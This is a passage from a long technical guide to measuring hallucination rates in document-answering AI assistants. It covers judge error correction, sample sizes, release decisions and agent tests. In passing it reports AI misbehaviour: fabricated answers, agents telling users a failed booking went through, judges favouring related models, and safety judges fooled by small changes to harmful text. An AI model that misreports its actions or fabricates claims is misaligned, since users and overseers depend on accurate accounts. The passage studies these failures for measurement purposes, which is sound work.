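| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.6% | 9% | 30.8% | 67% |
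| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2% | 49.9% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.1% | 9% | 34.7% | 54% |

If the error rates hold for these answers, which is a strong assumption, more than half of o1-preview's answers were ungrounded, and the real gap between the models was about twice as large as the gap on the leaderboard.

### Why the error rates must come from the company's own answers

A judge's error rates depend on the answers it labels. An invented paragraph is much easier to catch than a missing condition in a clause that refers to another contract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a detection rate of 55% on one set of answers and 28% on another, and these rates would lead to very different corrections for its errors.

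OpenAI's o3 is a more extreme example, with 63.8% of its answers failing in the December 2025 results. In validation, the two judges detected an average of 58% of ungrounded answers, so they should have flagged only about 58% of o3's answers even if all of them were ungrounded. The formula gives a true rate of 116%, which is impossible. Evasive answers, which also count as failures, may explain part of the excess. The judges may also have caught o3's errors more often than errors in the validation set, perhaps because each of o3's answers contained several.

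The problem is worse when a company compares two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used AI judges to mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw labels from the judge Mistral Large, and 33 points less accurate after both models were corrected with one shared pair of error rates. The value of *d* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The same arithmetic applies to answers drawn from documents, so a company choosing between two assistants should have people label a sample of each one's answers.

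### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by *d* − *f*, which is less than 1. Suppose the judge labels *n* answers and flags a share *o* of them, and people have labelled *u* ungrounded and *g* grounded answers to measure its errors. The approximate 95% margin on the corrected rate is

1.96 × √[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*u* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*g* ] / (*d* − *f*)

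The three terms inside the root account for chance variation in the test, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If a judge with Claude's 2024 error rates flags 150 of 1,000 answers, the corrected rate is 8.4%. With 62 ungrounded and 344 grounded answers in the human sample, the margin is 9 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 17%. Having the judge label a million more answers would reduce the margin only to about 7.5 points. Most of the remaining margin comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because most of the answers are grounded.

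A company that doesn't correct for the judge's errors will be far too confident in the rate it measures. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues found that the usual confidence interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as it should.

Resampling is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used a judge that had caught 61 of 70 similar pairs in a labelled sample and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. The researchers redrew their papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method still assumes that the judge has the same error rates on pairs of human reviews, which were not in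 the labelled sample. The researchers call this assumption plausible but untested.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

If the 406 human-labelled answers used to correct the judge in the example were a random sample from the company's own assistant, the company could estimate the rate of ungrounded answers by counting them, without the judge. At a true rate of 8.4%, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with 9 points for the corrected judge.

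Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats a plain human count that uses the same number of human labels. By their formula, if the true rate is 5%, the judge has to be right about 96% of the time on both grounded and ungrounded answers. The FACTS judges are far less accurate than that. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough to beat the human count at any true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

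A method called PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference") makes better use of both kinds of label. It starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 random answers and find 8% ungrounded. The judge flags 18% of those 200 but only 15% of several thousand others, so the sample was probably a little worse than average. The correction subtracts this 3-point difference, multiplied by a weight λ that depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones. For a judge like Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, λ would be about 0.25, which gives 8% − 0.25 × 3 points, or about 7.3%. With a useless judge, λ falls to zero and the estimate stays at 8%.

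How much precision judge labels add depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. With Claude's error rates, thousands of judge labels would add about as much precision as 25 more human labels. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, they would make the 200 human labels about as precise as 780 human labels alone.

Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested, though in the biology comparison it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead of Qwen instead of 4.8. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise than the correction formula. However, the human-labelled sample must come from the same batch of answers, because Lee and colleagues show that this type of estimate becomes biased if the true rate has changed since people labelled the sample. The correction formula avoids this bias as long as *d* and *f* have stayed the same.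 A company that can label a fresh sample each quarter should use PPI++, but one that has to reuse last year's labels is safer with the formula.

Even a weak judge can help a company find errors to repair. In the 2024 FACTS sample, Claude flagged 73 answers, 18% of the total. People who read only those would have found 34 of the 62 ungrounded answers.

### RAGAS scores and human ratings

Many companies use RAGAS scores without a human check, but critics say the scores agree poorly with human judgments. The evidence is mixed, partly because studies compare different things.

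The original paper, *Ragas* (2023), tested how often the tool and human annotators preferred the same answer in a pair. For faithfulness, they agreed 95% of the time, according to figures quoted in *RAGXplain* (2025). That is a good result, but picking the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether a single answer contains an unsupported claim. *RAGChecker* (2024) also compared RAGAS and other metrics with human preferences between pairs of answers, but for correctness and completeness instead of grounding.

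*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) seems to be the study that most directly supports the critics. Brabant, who works at the French telecoms company Orange, tested the company's assistant on 96 questions about internal documents. Two colleagues rated the answers from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. The four faithfulness and hallucination metrics, from RAGAS and similar libraries, correlated only weakly with the ratings.

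But the colleagues were rating overall quality against a reference answer, which those metrics don't use. An answer that faithfully repeats the wrong passage deserves a low mark from the colleagues and a high faithfulness score. The study is therefore good evidence against using faithfulness to measure whether answers are right, but weak evidence about whether RAGAS detects unsupported claims. Brabant also warns that a metric could correlate well with human ratings just by reflecting which questions are easy, so a check should include at least two systems.

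Studies that asked people about faithfulness itself found better agreement. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with those from RAGAS, which used GPT-5.1 as its judge. By the paper's own account, 50 answers are too few to establish whether RAGAS correctly ranks the 122 system configurations in the study.

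*ragR* (2026) describes a version of RAGAS for the programming language R and concludes that its scores closely match those of two annotators. Subtracting the average faithfulness scores from 1 makes the match look less close.

| Experiment (30 questions each) | Unsupported share, tool | Unsupported share, people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 9.4% |

In the first experiment, a difference of only 0.08 between two faithfulness scores doubled the apparent hallucination rate. The experiment used 30 questions, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

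Like Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer is good. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a RAG system in production, three annotators gave an average faithfulness rating of 4.78 out of 5, and the judge Qwen3-32B gave 4.82, yet alpha among the annotators was almost zero. A sample with so few bad answers is also a poor test of how well the judge catches errors.

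"Faithfulness" also means different things in different tools. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems that searched for documents scored about 0.90 on the DeepEval library's faithfulness metric, while a model that received no documents scored 0.978. DeepEval counted only claims that contradicted the context as errors, and the model without documents had no context to contradict. A company that relied on this score alone could conclude that it should stop retrieving documents.

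### Judges that favour related models

A judge may be too generous to an assistant from the same supplier. Jacovi and colleagues measured an advantage of about 3% when a model judged its own answers, but the advantage was uneven. On the public half of FACTS, the Claude judge ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. On the private half, the Claude judge ranked it fourth too. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Gemma 4 31B wrongly ranked the related Gemma 3 below Qwen, so judges do not always favour models from their own family.

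Three percentage points of favouritism is small compared with the differences that prompt templates cause, but it could hide most of a 5% hallucination rate. Using a judge from a different supplier is a simple precaution. If the company measures the judge's error rates on the assistant's own answers, those rates will include any favouritism, and the correction will remove it on average.

### Whether human labels are a sound standard

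*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that researchers adopted AI judges before establishing that the judges measure what they are supposed to. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones, but studies often collect the human scores with vague definitions and inconsistent scales. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used the same summarisation benchmark to validate judges, and only one used the benchmark's own definition of fluency.

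They also cite research in which judges applied their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, or changed their verdicts because of an answer's length or style. In one study of safety judges, small changes to harmful text led a judge to pass all of it. The correction formula can handle a steady error, but an error that varies with style is much harder to correct, because *d* and *f* will change when the company edits its system prompt and the assistant starts to write differently.

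These criticisms apply less to a narrow test than to broad quality scores. Whether a passage supports a claim is a more definite question than whether a summary is fluent, and trained annotators with a written guide can agree on most cases, though not the hardest. Chehbouni and colleagues call for judges to be validated for each task, which a company can do with a labelled sample of its own answers. Their argument also implies that a judge's good results on a public benchmark, a common shortcut, can't replace that sample, especially since the judge's training data may have included the benchmark.

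### When the judge changes

Suppliers retire models, so a company that tracks its hallucination rate for several years will have to change judges. Suppose its assistant has a steady true rate of 8%. A judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates from 2024 would report about 15%, and one with GPT-5's from 2025 would report about 31%. Switching from the first judge to the second would roughly double the measured rate, even though the assistant had not changed. FACTS Grounding had a similar break in December 2025.

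The company can repair the break if it has kept its human-labelled answers. As Fiedler points out, it can run the new judge on them to get new values of *d* and *f* without more human labelling. It should also run both judges on the same recent batch and correct each result with that judge's error rates. If the corrected rates differ by more than their margins of error, the old labelled answers probably no longer resemble the assistant's current answers, and people need to label a new sample.

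The company needs to notice when the judge changes. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so the company should use a dated version where the supplier offers one. It should also store the judge's version and prompt with every result. It can also run the judge on the same 100 labelled answers every month. If the verdicts change, the judge has changed.

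## How many questions, prompts and runs a reliable rate needs

Even if every label is right, a small test can give a very different hallucination rate from a larger one. The first version of RIKER, the test built from synthetic leases, had 110 questions at a prompt length of 32,000 tokens, and about 11 of them were unanswerable probes. Roig ran every question eight times at a temperature of 0.4. GLM-4.5 never fabricated an answer to a probe, while Qwen3-Next-80B did so 40.9% of the time. In the larger test of March 2026, Roig's lowest rates for these models at the same prompt length were 1.19% and 7.04%. A buyer who saw only the first result would have ruled out Qwen3-Next, although it was one of seven models out of 35 with a rate below 10% in the larger test.

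The tests differed in size and documents, and the second test's figures are each model's best result across four temperatures. In the first paper, Roig had already called the 40.9% an anomaly, because Qwen3-Next did much better on longer prompts (9.6% at 128,000 tokens), and attributed it to the small number of probes.

That explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap. The 40.9% is 36 fabrications in 88 answers, which could come from four probes failing in all eight runs and a fifth failing in four. If the runs mostly repeated one another, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 68%. A follow-up with four sets of 150 probes gave 19.9%, which is inside that range, but 7.04% is well outside it. (The paper gives two prompt lengths for the follow-up, and the token totals fit the shorter one, 32,000 tokens.) The kinds of probe, the software or something else probably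 also changed before the March test.

### What a small test can establish

GLM-4.5's perfect score on 11 questions is weak evidence of a low fabrication rate. If a model's true fabrication rate is *p* and the questions are independent, its chance of answering *n* questions without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 11 questions, that chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches 24%. For 300 questions, this threshold falls to about 1%. In larger tests, the threshold is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. Confirming EY's hypothetical audit limit of one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs would therefore take about 3,000 outputs with no unsupported claims.

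These calculations treat the test questions as a random sample of all the questions people might ask. The idea is standard in survey statistics, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators of language models to adopt it and to report the uncertainty of every score. For a rate *r* measured on *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

This formula works badly when errors are rare and the test is short. With no errors, *r* and the margin are both 0, so GLM-4.5's result becomes 0% ± 0. Even if an assistant's true error rate is 2%, about 13% of 100-question tests will contain no errors.

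Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates to check the usual confidence interval formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They spread the true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so the shortfall is probably larger at the low rates typical of hallucination tests. They accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions, but few companies will have that many about their own documents.

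For smaller tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. The table uses it for the last column.

| Independent questions | Highest plausible rate if there are no errors | Plausible range if 5% of answers are ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1% to 24% |
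| 100 | 3% | 2% to 11% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% to 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.3% to 5.8% |

### Why more runs do not replace more questions

Running a question again shows how much the answer varies, but it adds nothing about questions outside the test. Miller splits the uncertainty accordingly. Variance is a measure of spread, and its square root multiplied by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each,

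variance of the rate = (variance between questions + variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Two runs per question then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Under the same assumption, a test with 11 questions has a margin of about 30 points with one run per question, 19 points with eight runs and 17 points with unlimited runs. Eight runs of 11 questions take 88 calls. Using those calls to ask 88 different questions once each would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

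*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on a coding benchmark and found a correlation of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same task. If RIKER's probes behaved like those tasks, eight runs of 11 probes would give as much information as 12 to 17 separate probes. Treating all 88 answers as independent would put Qwen3-Next's true rate between 31% and 51%, a range that excludes the 19.9% from the follow-up.

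Repeated runs are useful for measuring a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from the model's accuracy on similar questions in general. Running 11 probes eight times gives a fairly good measure of accuracy on those probes but a poor one of general accuracy. Accuracy on the fixed set is enough for a company whose test contains every question that matters, such as one on each of its 40 safety procedures. If staff will ask other questions too, the company needs to know general accuracy, which has a wider margin of error. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed set without good evidence that they differ in general.

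The right balance between questions and runs also depends on the task. In NIST's analysis, a group of models scored about 83% on both word problems about tables and formal logic problems. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, so extra questions would help most there. On the logic problems, results varied more between runs of the same question, so extra runs would help more than on the table problems.

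Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid repeated runs, unless the assistant will run at that temperature, because the setting can change the rate itself. Suppose an assistant choosing between "yes" and "no" is wrong 40% of the time on every question. At temperature 0 it always picks the likelier answer, so its measured error rate falls to zero. The 2.38-point gap between Roig's two identical servers arose at temperature 0, so the setting doesn't remove all the noise either.

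### Spending a fixed number of calls

A test with several prompts has two more sources of variation. Some prompts produce more errors overall, and some cause trouble only on particular questions, which statisticians call an interaction. If the tester runs every prompt on every question, the variance of the average rate is

*V*(questions)/*N* + *V*(prompts)/*P* + *V*(interaction)/(*N* × *P*) + *V*(runs)/(*N* × *P* × *R*)

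for *N* questions, *P* prompts and *R* runs. Each part shrinks only with its own count. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a longer version that also covers judges and temperatures.

Suppose a supplier's assistant has an average hallucination rate of 5%, and a pilot test gives variances of 0.0200 for questions, 0.0002 for prompts, 0.0100 for their interaction and 0.0173 for runs. Even the small prompt variance means that rates under different system prompts typically lie about 1.4 percentage points from the average. The supplier has a budget of 1,200 calls and wants a rate that holds for the system prompts its customers will write. A company that has already fixed its system prompt needs only the rate for that prompt.

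| How to spend 1,200 calls | Supplier's margin, any customer's prompt | Company's margin, its own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, 1 prompt, 4 runs | ±3.5 points | ±2.1 points |
| 300 questions, 4 prompts, 1 run | ±2.3 points | Not applicable |
| 150 questions, 8 prompts, 1 run | ±2.6 points | Not applicable |
| 1,200 questions, 1 prompt, 1 run | ±3.0 points | ±1.2 points |
| 1,200 questions, 20 prompts on 60 questions each | ±1.4 points | Not applicable |

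The company should use all its calls on new questions. The supplier gains from using several prompts, and does best by spreading them across many questions instead of running every prompt on every question. With only 300 questions, running each one with four prompts is a much better use of the calls than running it four times with one prompt. But writing each question and labelling each answer usually costs more than the calls, so a company with 300 good questions may reasonably stop there.

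The supplier can easily overestimate the precision of a large test that uses only one prompt. With 1,200 questions, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.2 points, but the real margin is 3.0 because adding questions doesn't reduce the variation between prompts. Messing found the same pattern in simulations, where the usual intervals contained the true value less often as a test grew because they narrowed around a figure that depended on one setup.

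Messing also tried this kind of planning on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A 30-question pilot indicated that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and differences between prompts for under 3%. The plan therefore added the other 170 available questions before adding any prompts. Running each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan for the same number of calls. Once the questions ran out, adding prompts eventually halved the error compared with a single-prompt, single-run test.

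Prompts may matter more in other tests, so a pilot should vary whatever will vary in use. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered most. Using three prompts and three judges on each of 141 items cut the standard error (the margin before multiplying by 1.96) by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five prompts and eight runs, still with three judges, cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

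### When prompts count as a sample

An average over prompts is informative about untested prompts only if the tested ones represent them. A supplier can get a representative set by drawing twenty system prompts at random from customers' accounts, whereas twenty written by one engineer would mostly reflect that engineer's habits.

The prompts must also set the same task. Messing requires the content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring to stay the same, so strict and lax instructions count as separate designs. Messing also treats different models and temperatures as separate designs, because people usually choose them deliberately. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners, lets researchers treat models as either a sample or a fixed choice, depending on what they want to generalise to.

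A company that draws 300 questions at random from its logs and runs them as typed has sampled employees' wording along with their questions, so it doesn't need paraphrases to estimate its average hallucination rate.

### Several questions about one document

The calculations so far assume that questions fail independently, but questions about the same document often fail together. If the search can't find the parental-leave policy, the assistant may get all ten questions about it wrong.

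The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between them. With 300 questions from 30 documents and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the test carries as much information as about 107 independent questions. If 5% of the answers are ungrounded, the plausible range widens from 3–8% to roughly 2–11%.

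Writing more questions about the same 30 documents helps little, because the test can never give more information than 30/0.2, or 150, independent questions. If the tester instead wrote two questions on each of 150 documents, the 300 questions would give as much information as 250 independent ones.

A tester who already has results can calculate the margin without estimating the correlation. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each document, the tester subtracts the number of errors expected at the overall rate from the actual number. The tester then squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root of the sum, and divides by the total number of questions to get the standard error.

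Suppose the 300 questions produce 15 errors, an average of half an error per document. If 15 documents have one error each, every document differs from the average by 0.5, and the margin is 1.8 points. If three documents have five errors each, the margin is 5.4 points. The formula for independent questions gives 2.5 points in both cases.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on public tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. A company therefore can't apply a correction from someone else's test, but it can use its own past results to plan its next test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is about this kind of planning.

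Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there is little data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula gave intervals of the right width for small tests. They prefer a Bayesian model that estimates a separate rate for each group of questions. A company without a statistician could put the reduced number of questions, such as 107, into the Wilson formula, which at least avoids a margin of zero. It should also examine the system's mistakes, since five from one policy probably have a single cause that someone can fix.

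### Deciding whether a new version is worse

Many companies will test each new version of an assistant and block it if the hallucination rate rises too much. Suppose the old and new versions both have a true rate of 5%, and the company tests each on a separate sample of 300 questions. The margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 300) = 3.5 points

A rule that blocks any version that scores at least 2 points worse would then wrongly block about one release in eight, or one or two a year on a monthly schedule. It would also let through about half of the versions that really were 2 points worse.

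Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the margin of error on the difference between them, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose that on 300 questions the old version makes 15 errors and the new one makes 21, with 12 questions that both get wrong. The difference in their error rates then comes only from the 3 questions that the old version alone gets wrong and the 9 that the new version alone gets wrong. The new version's rate is 2 points higher, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.8 points if the same totals had come from separate samples.

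Even so, the rise could be due to chance. If the versions were equally good, each of those 12 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen about 15% of the time. With so few disagreements, this exact calculation is safer than the margin.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a paired test:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per question / (difference to detect)²

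The two constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. For the assistant above, detecting a 2-point rise takes about 780 questions if both versions answer the same ones and disagree on 4% of them. If each version answered a separate sample, each would need about 2,200 questions.

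Extra runs help more when comparing two versions on the same questions than when measuring a single rate. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions, so more of the remaining variation comes from differences between runs. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 shared questions, running each version ten times instead of once reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

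Comparing two versions also requires less certainty about the prompt's effect than measuring one version's rate. If a prompt adds two points to both versions' rates, the difference stays the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* therefore uses one measure of reliability for rankings and a stricter one for absolute scores, such as those checked against a pass mark. A company that requires a rate below 5% needs a more careful test than a company that only wants to know whether the new version is better.

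A better release rule would use the largest rise the company could accept, say 3 points. The company would release the new version if the whole interval for the difference was below 3 points and block it if the whole interval was above. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points, which includes 3, so the company would need to test more questions. It should decide in advance how many to add, because a team that keeps testing until a version passes will eventually get a lucky result. The company should fix serious errors, such as a wrong deadline for parental leave, without waiting for these tests.

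### Reporting the best of many prompts

The same kind of luck affects a team that tries many system prompts and reports the best. Suppose the team tests 20 prompts, each on its own 300 questions, and all have a true error rate of 5%. The best will typically show 8 or 9 errors, or about 3%. The team would report a large improvement, but that prompt's error rate on new questions would probably be about 5%. Running all 20 prompts on the same questions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

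The remedy is to measure the chosen prompt's rate on questions that weren't used to choose it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, lists skipping this step among the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning. It also recommends running each question several times, calculating how many questions the test needs, and recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. That record shows whether a 3% rate came from one attempt or was the best of 20.

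As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, though it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more than the percentages. For a company with 300 questions, this split leaves only 60 to 90 for the reported rate. If none of 60 answers contained an error, the true rate could still be almost 5%. A company choosing between two or three prompts could instead use 75 of its 300 questions to choose and 225 to measure the rate.

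## Whether a test result predicts errors in use

A test can measure a hallucination rate precisely and still fail to predict the rate in use. A company could test its assistant on 10,000 questions, have experts label every answer, and get a margin of error below half a percentage point. But that margin accounts only for chance variation in which questions were drawn from a larger pool. If staff ask different questions from those in the pool, the rate in use could easily be twice as high.

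### The mix of questions

Suppose an assistant gives ungrounded answers to 2% of the questions that are answerable from its documents, and invents answers to 20% of those that aren't. In the test, 10% of questions are unanswerable, but the share rises to 30% in use because staff don't know what the documents contain.

| Type of question | Error rate | Share of test | Share of live questions |
|---|---|---|---|
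| Answerable | 2% | 90% | 70% |
| Unanswerable | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Overall error rate (per question) | | 3.8% | 7.4% |

With 10,000 test questions, the 3.8% would have a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the company would be very confident in an error rate about half the real one.

The company can correct for the mix by reweighting the test result with the live shares, as in the earlier example with styles of question: 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%. Logs don't record whether the documents contained an answer, so someone has to check a random sample of live questions to estimate the shares. With a sample of 300, the 30% share has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which moves the final rate by about 0.9 percentage points either way.

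The test also needs enough questions of each type. If 100 of 1,000 test questions are unanswerable, the reweighted 7.4% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, even if the share of each type in live use is exactly right. With 500 unanswerable questions, the margin falls to 1.4 points. A company that plans to reweight should therefore include a larger share of the error-prone types than staff ask.

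Reweighting can't help with question types missing from the test. Suppose a tenth of live questions are follow-ups, such as "and what about part-timers?", and the test has none. If the error rate on the other nine tenths is 7.4%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6.7%, if the assistant never errs on follow-ups, to 16.7%, if it always does. The only way to narrow that range is to label some follow-ups.

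The method also assumes that questions of one type are as hard in the test as in use. A side experiment in *HalluHard* gives a reason to doubt this for unanswerable questions. The researchers asked models about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones, with no documents to consult. The models declined more often when the item was invented and made something up more often when it was real. If the same holds for company documents, a question about a policy that never existed may be too easy, and a question about a real policy that omits the requested detail would be a better test.

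### What changes after the test

Suppose the company moves the deadline for approving carried-over leave from 15 December to 30 November but leaves the old policy in the document store. Many staff will ask about the deadline that autumn. A test that uses a spring copy of the documents can't reveal that the assistant still gives the old date.

Running the test on both the saved copy and the current documents, each with its own answer key, helps to find why results changed. If results on the saved copy stay the same but those on the current documents get worse, the new documents are probably the cause. If results on the saved copy get worse, the model or other software has probably changed. If neither set of results changes but staff get more bad answers, staff are probably asking different questions. The assistant itself can cause this, because people who get good answers about holidays may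 start to ask about pensions, and people who get bad ones may stop asking.

A test result also becomes a worse predictor of errors in use when a team keeps editing the system prompt until the assistant answers the test questions correctly. For example, if the assistant misses a question about parental leave and the team adds the relevant rule to the prompt, the test score improves, but the assistant is no better on rules that the test leaves out.

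*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a check on whether repeated use of a test had distorted its results. The team had used the same 500 past conversations to compare many versions of a customer-support assistant for a bank's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. They then tested two of the versions on 500 later conversations with other customers. An AI judge flagged 8.6% of the chosen version's answers on the original set and 7.1% on the later one. For a rival version, the rates were 13.6% and 11.2%. Neither version did worse on the new set, and the ratio between their rates hardly changed, so repeated use had probably not distorted the results much. But the later conversations took place only two weeks after the originals, and the margin of error on the 7.1% is over two percentage points, so the check could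 have missed a small effect.

### Long conversations

Most hallucination tests use single questions, but employees often ask follow-ups. HalluHard uses three-turn conversations, which begin with 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another model uses the conversation to write a natural follow-up question. The model under test always receives the whole conversation, along with instructions to cite a source for every factual claim.

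A judge model then extracts the claims, searches the web, and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based fields and checked five claims per answer. For programming, the judge checks for invented software packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole answer. The overall average therefore mixes rates per claim with a rate per answer.

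| Field (February 2026 results) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search helped most with research and medical questions, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Claude on programming. It prevented invented sources much more effectively than invented details. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The researchers note that the models often could not open the PDFs they found. A company whose policies are PDFs could check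 whether its own search software has the same problem.

These labels are reasonably good but not precise. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from ten answers on research papers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the judge's decisions matched theirs on 87.9%. Newer models may do better than those in the table.

On the tasks that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. The researchers suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming the rate fell, apparently because conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes. Because the type of question also changed, comparing earlier and later turns can't isolate the effect of earlier mistakes.

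A company can test whether an assistant relies on its own earlier answers by asking the same follow-up question after two different conversation histories. Suppose the assistant has correctly said in one history that five days carry over, and has said eight in the other. The employee then asks, "so how many should I put on the form?" If the assistant answers five after the first history and eight after the second, it is relying on its earlier answer instead of the policy.

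HalluHard's error rates are a poor guide to how often a policy assistant will err, because its questions are deliberately difficult and models answer them from memory or the open web. Its finding that errors increase over a conversation is more useful, because if a policy assistant's errors also increase, a test made of single questions will understate its error rate in use.

### Agents that search and act

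An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a payroll system. More steps give it more chances to make an error. If each of 20 steps had an independent 1% chance of introducing an unsupported claim, about 18% of tasks would contain at least one. Real steps are not independent, since an agent can correct an earlier mistake or repeat it in later steps.

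Question-and-answer tests often leave out the conditions that cause errors in use. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tested twelve models in situations such as an earlier error in the agent's record, an unexpected change on the screen, or an impossible goal. Hallucination rates were often above 30%. The models are old now, but a company could reuse the situations. For example, it could make the leave-booking system return an error and check whether the agent tells the employee that the booking went through.

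Scoring only whether an agent completed its task can also favour one that makes things up. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested financial agents on 230 questions, scoring how well each response met the task's requirements and then deducting points for hallucinated claims. After the deductions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first. Some neighbouring places are too close to separate, but hallucination rates differed widely. Eight of the systems made hallucinated claims in at least 16.5% of their responses, while four GPT systems did so in at most 3.1%.

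### A test compared with audited conversations

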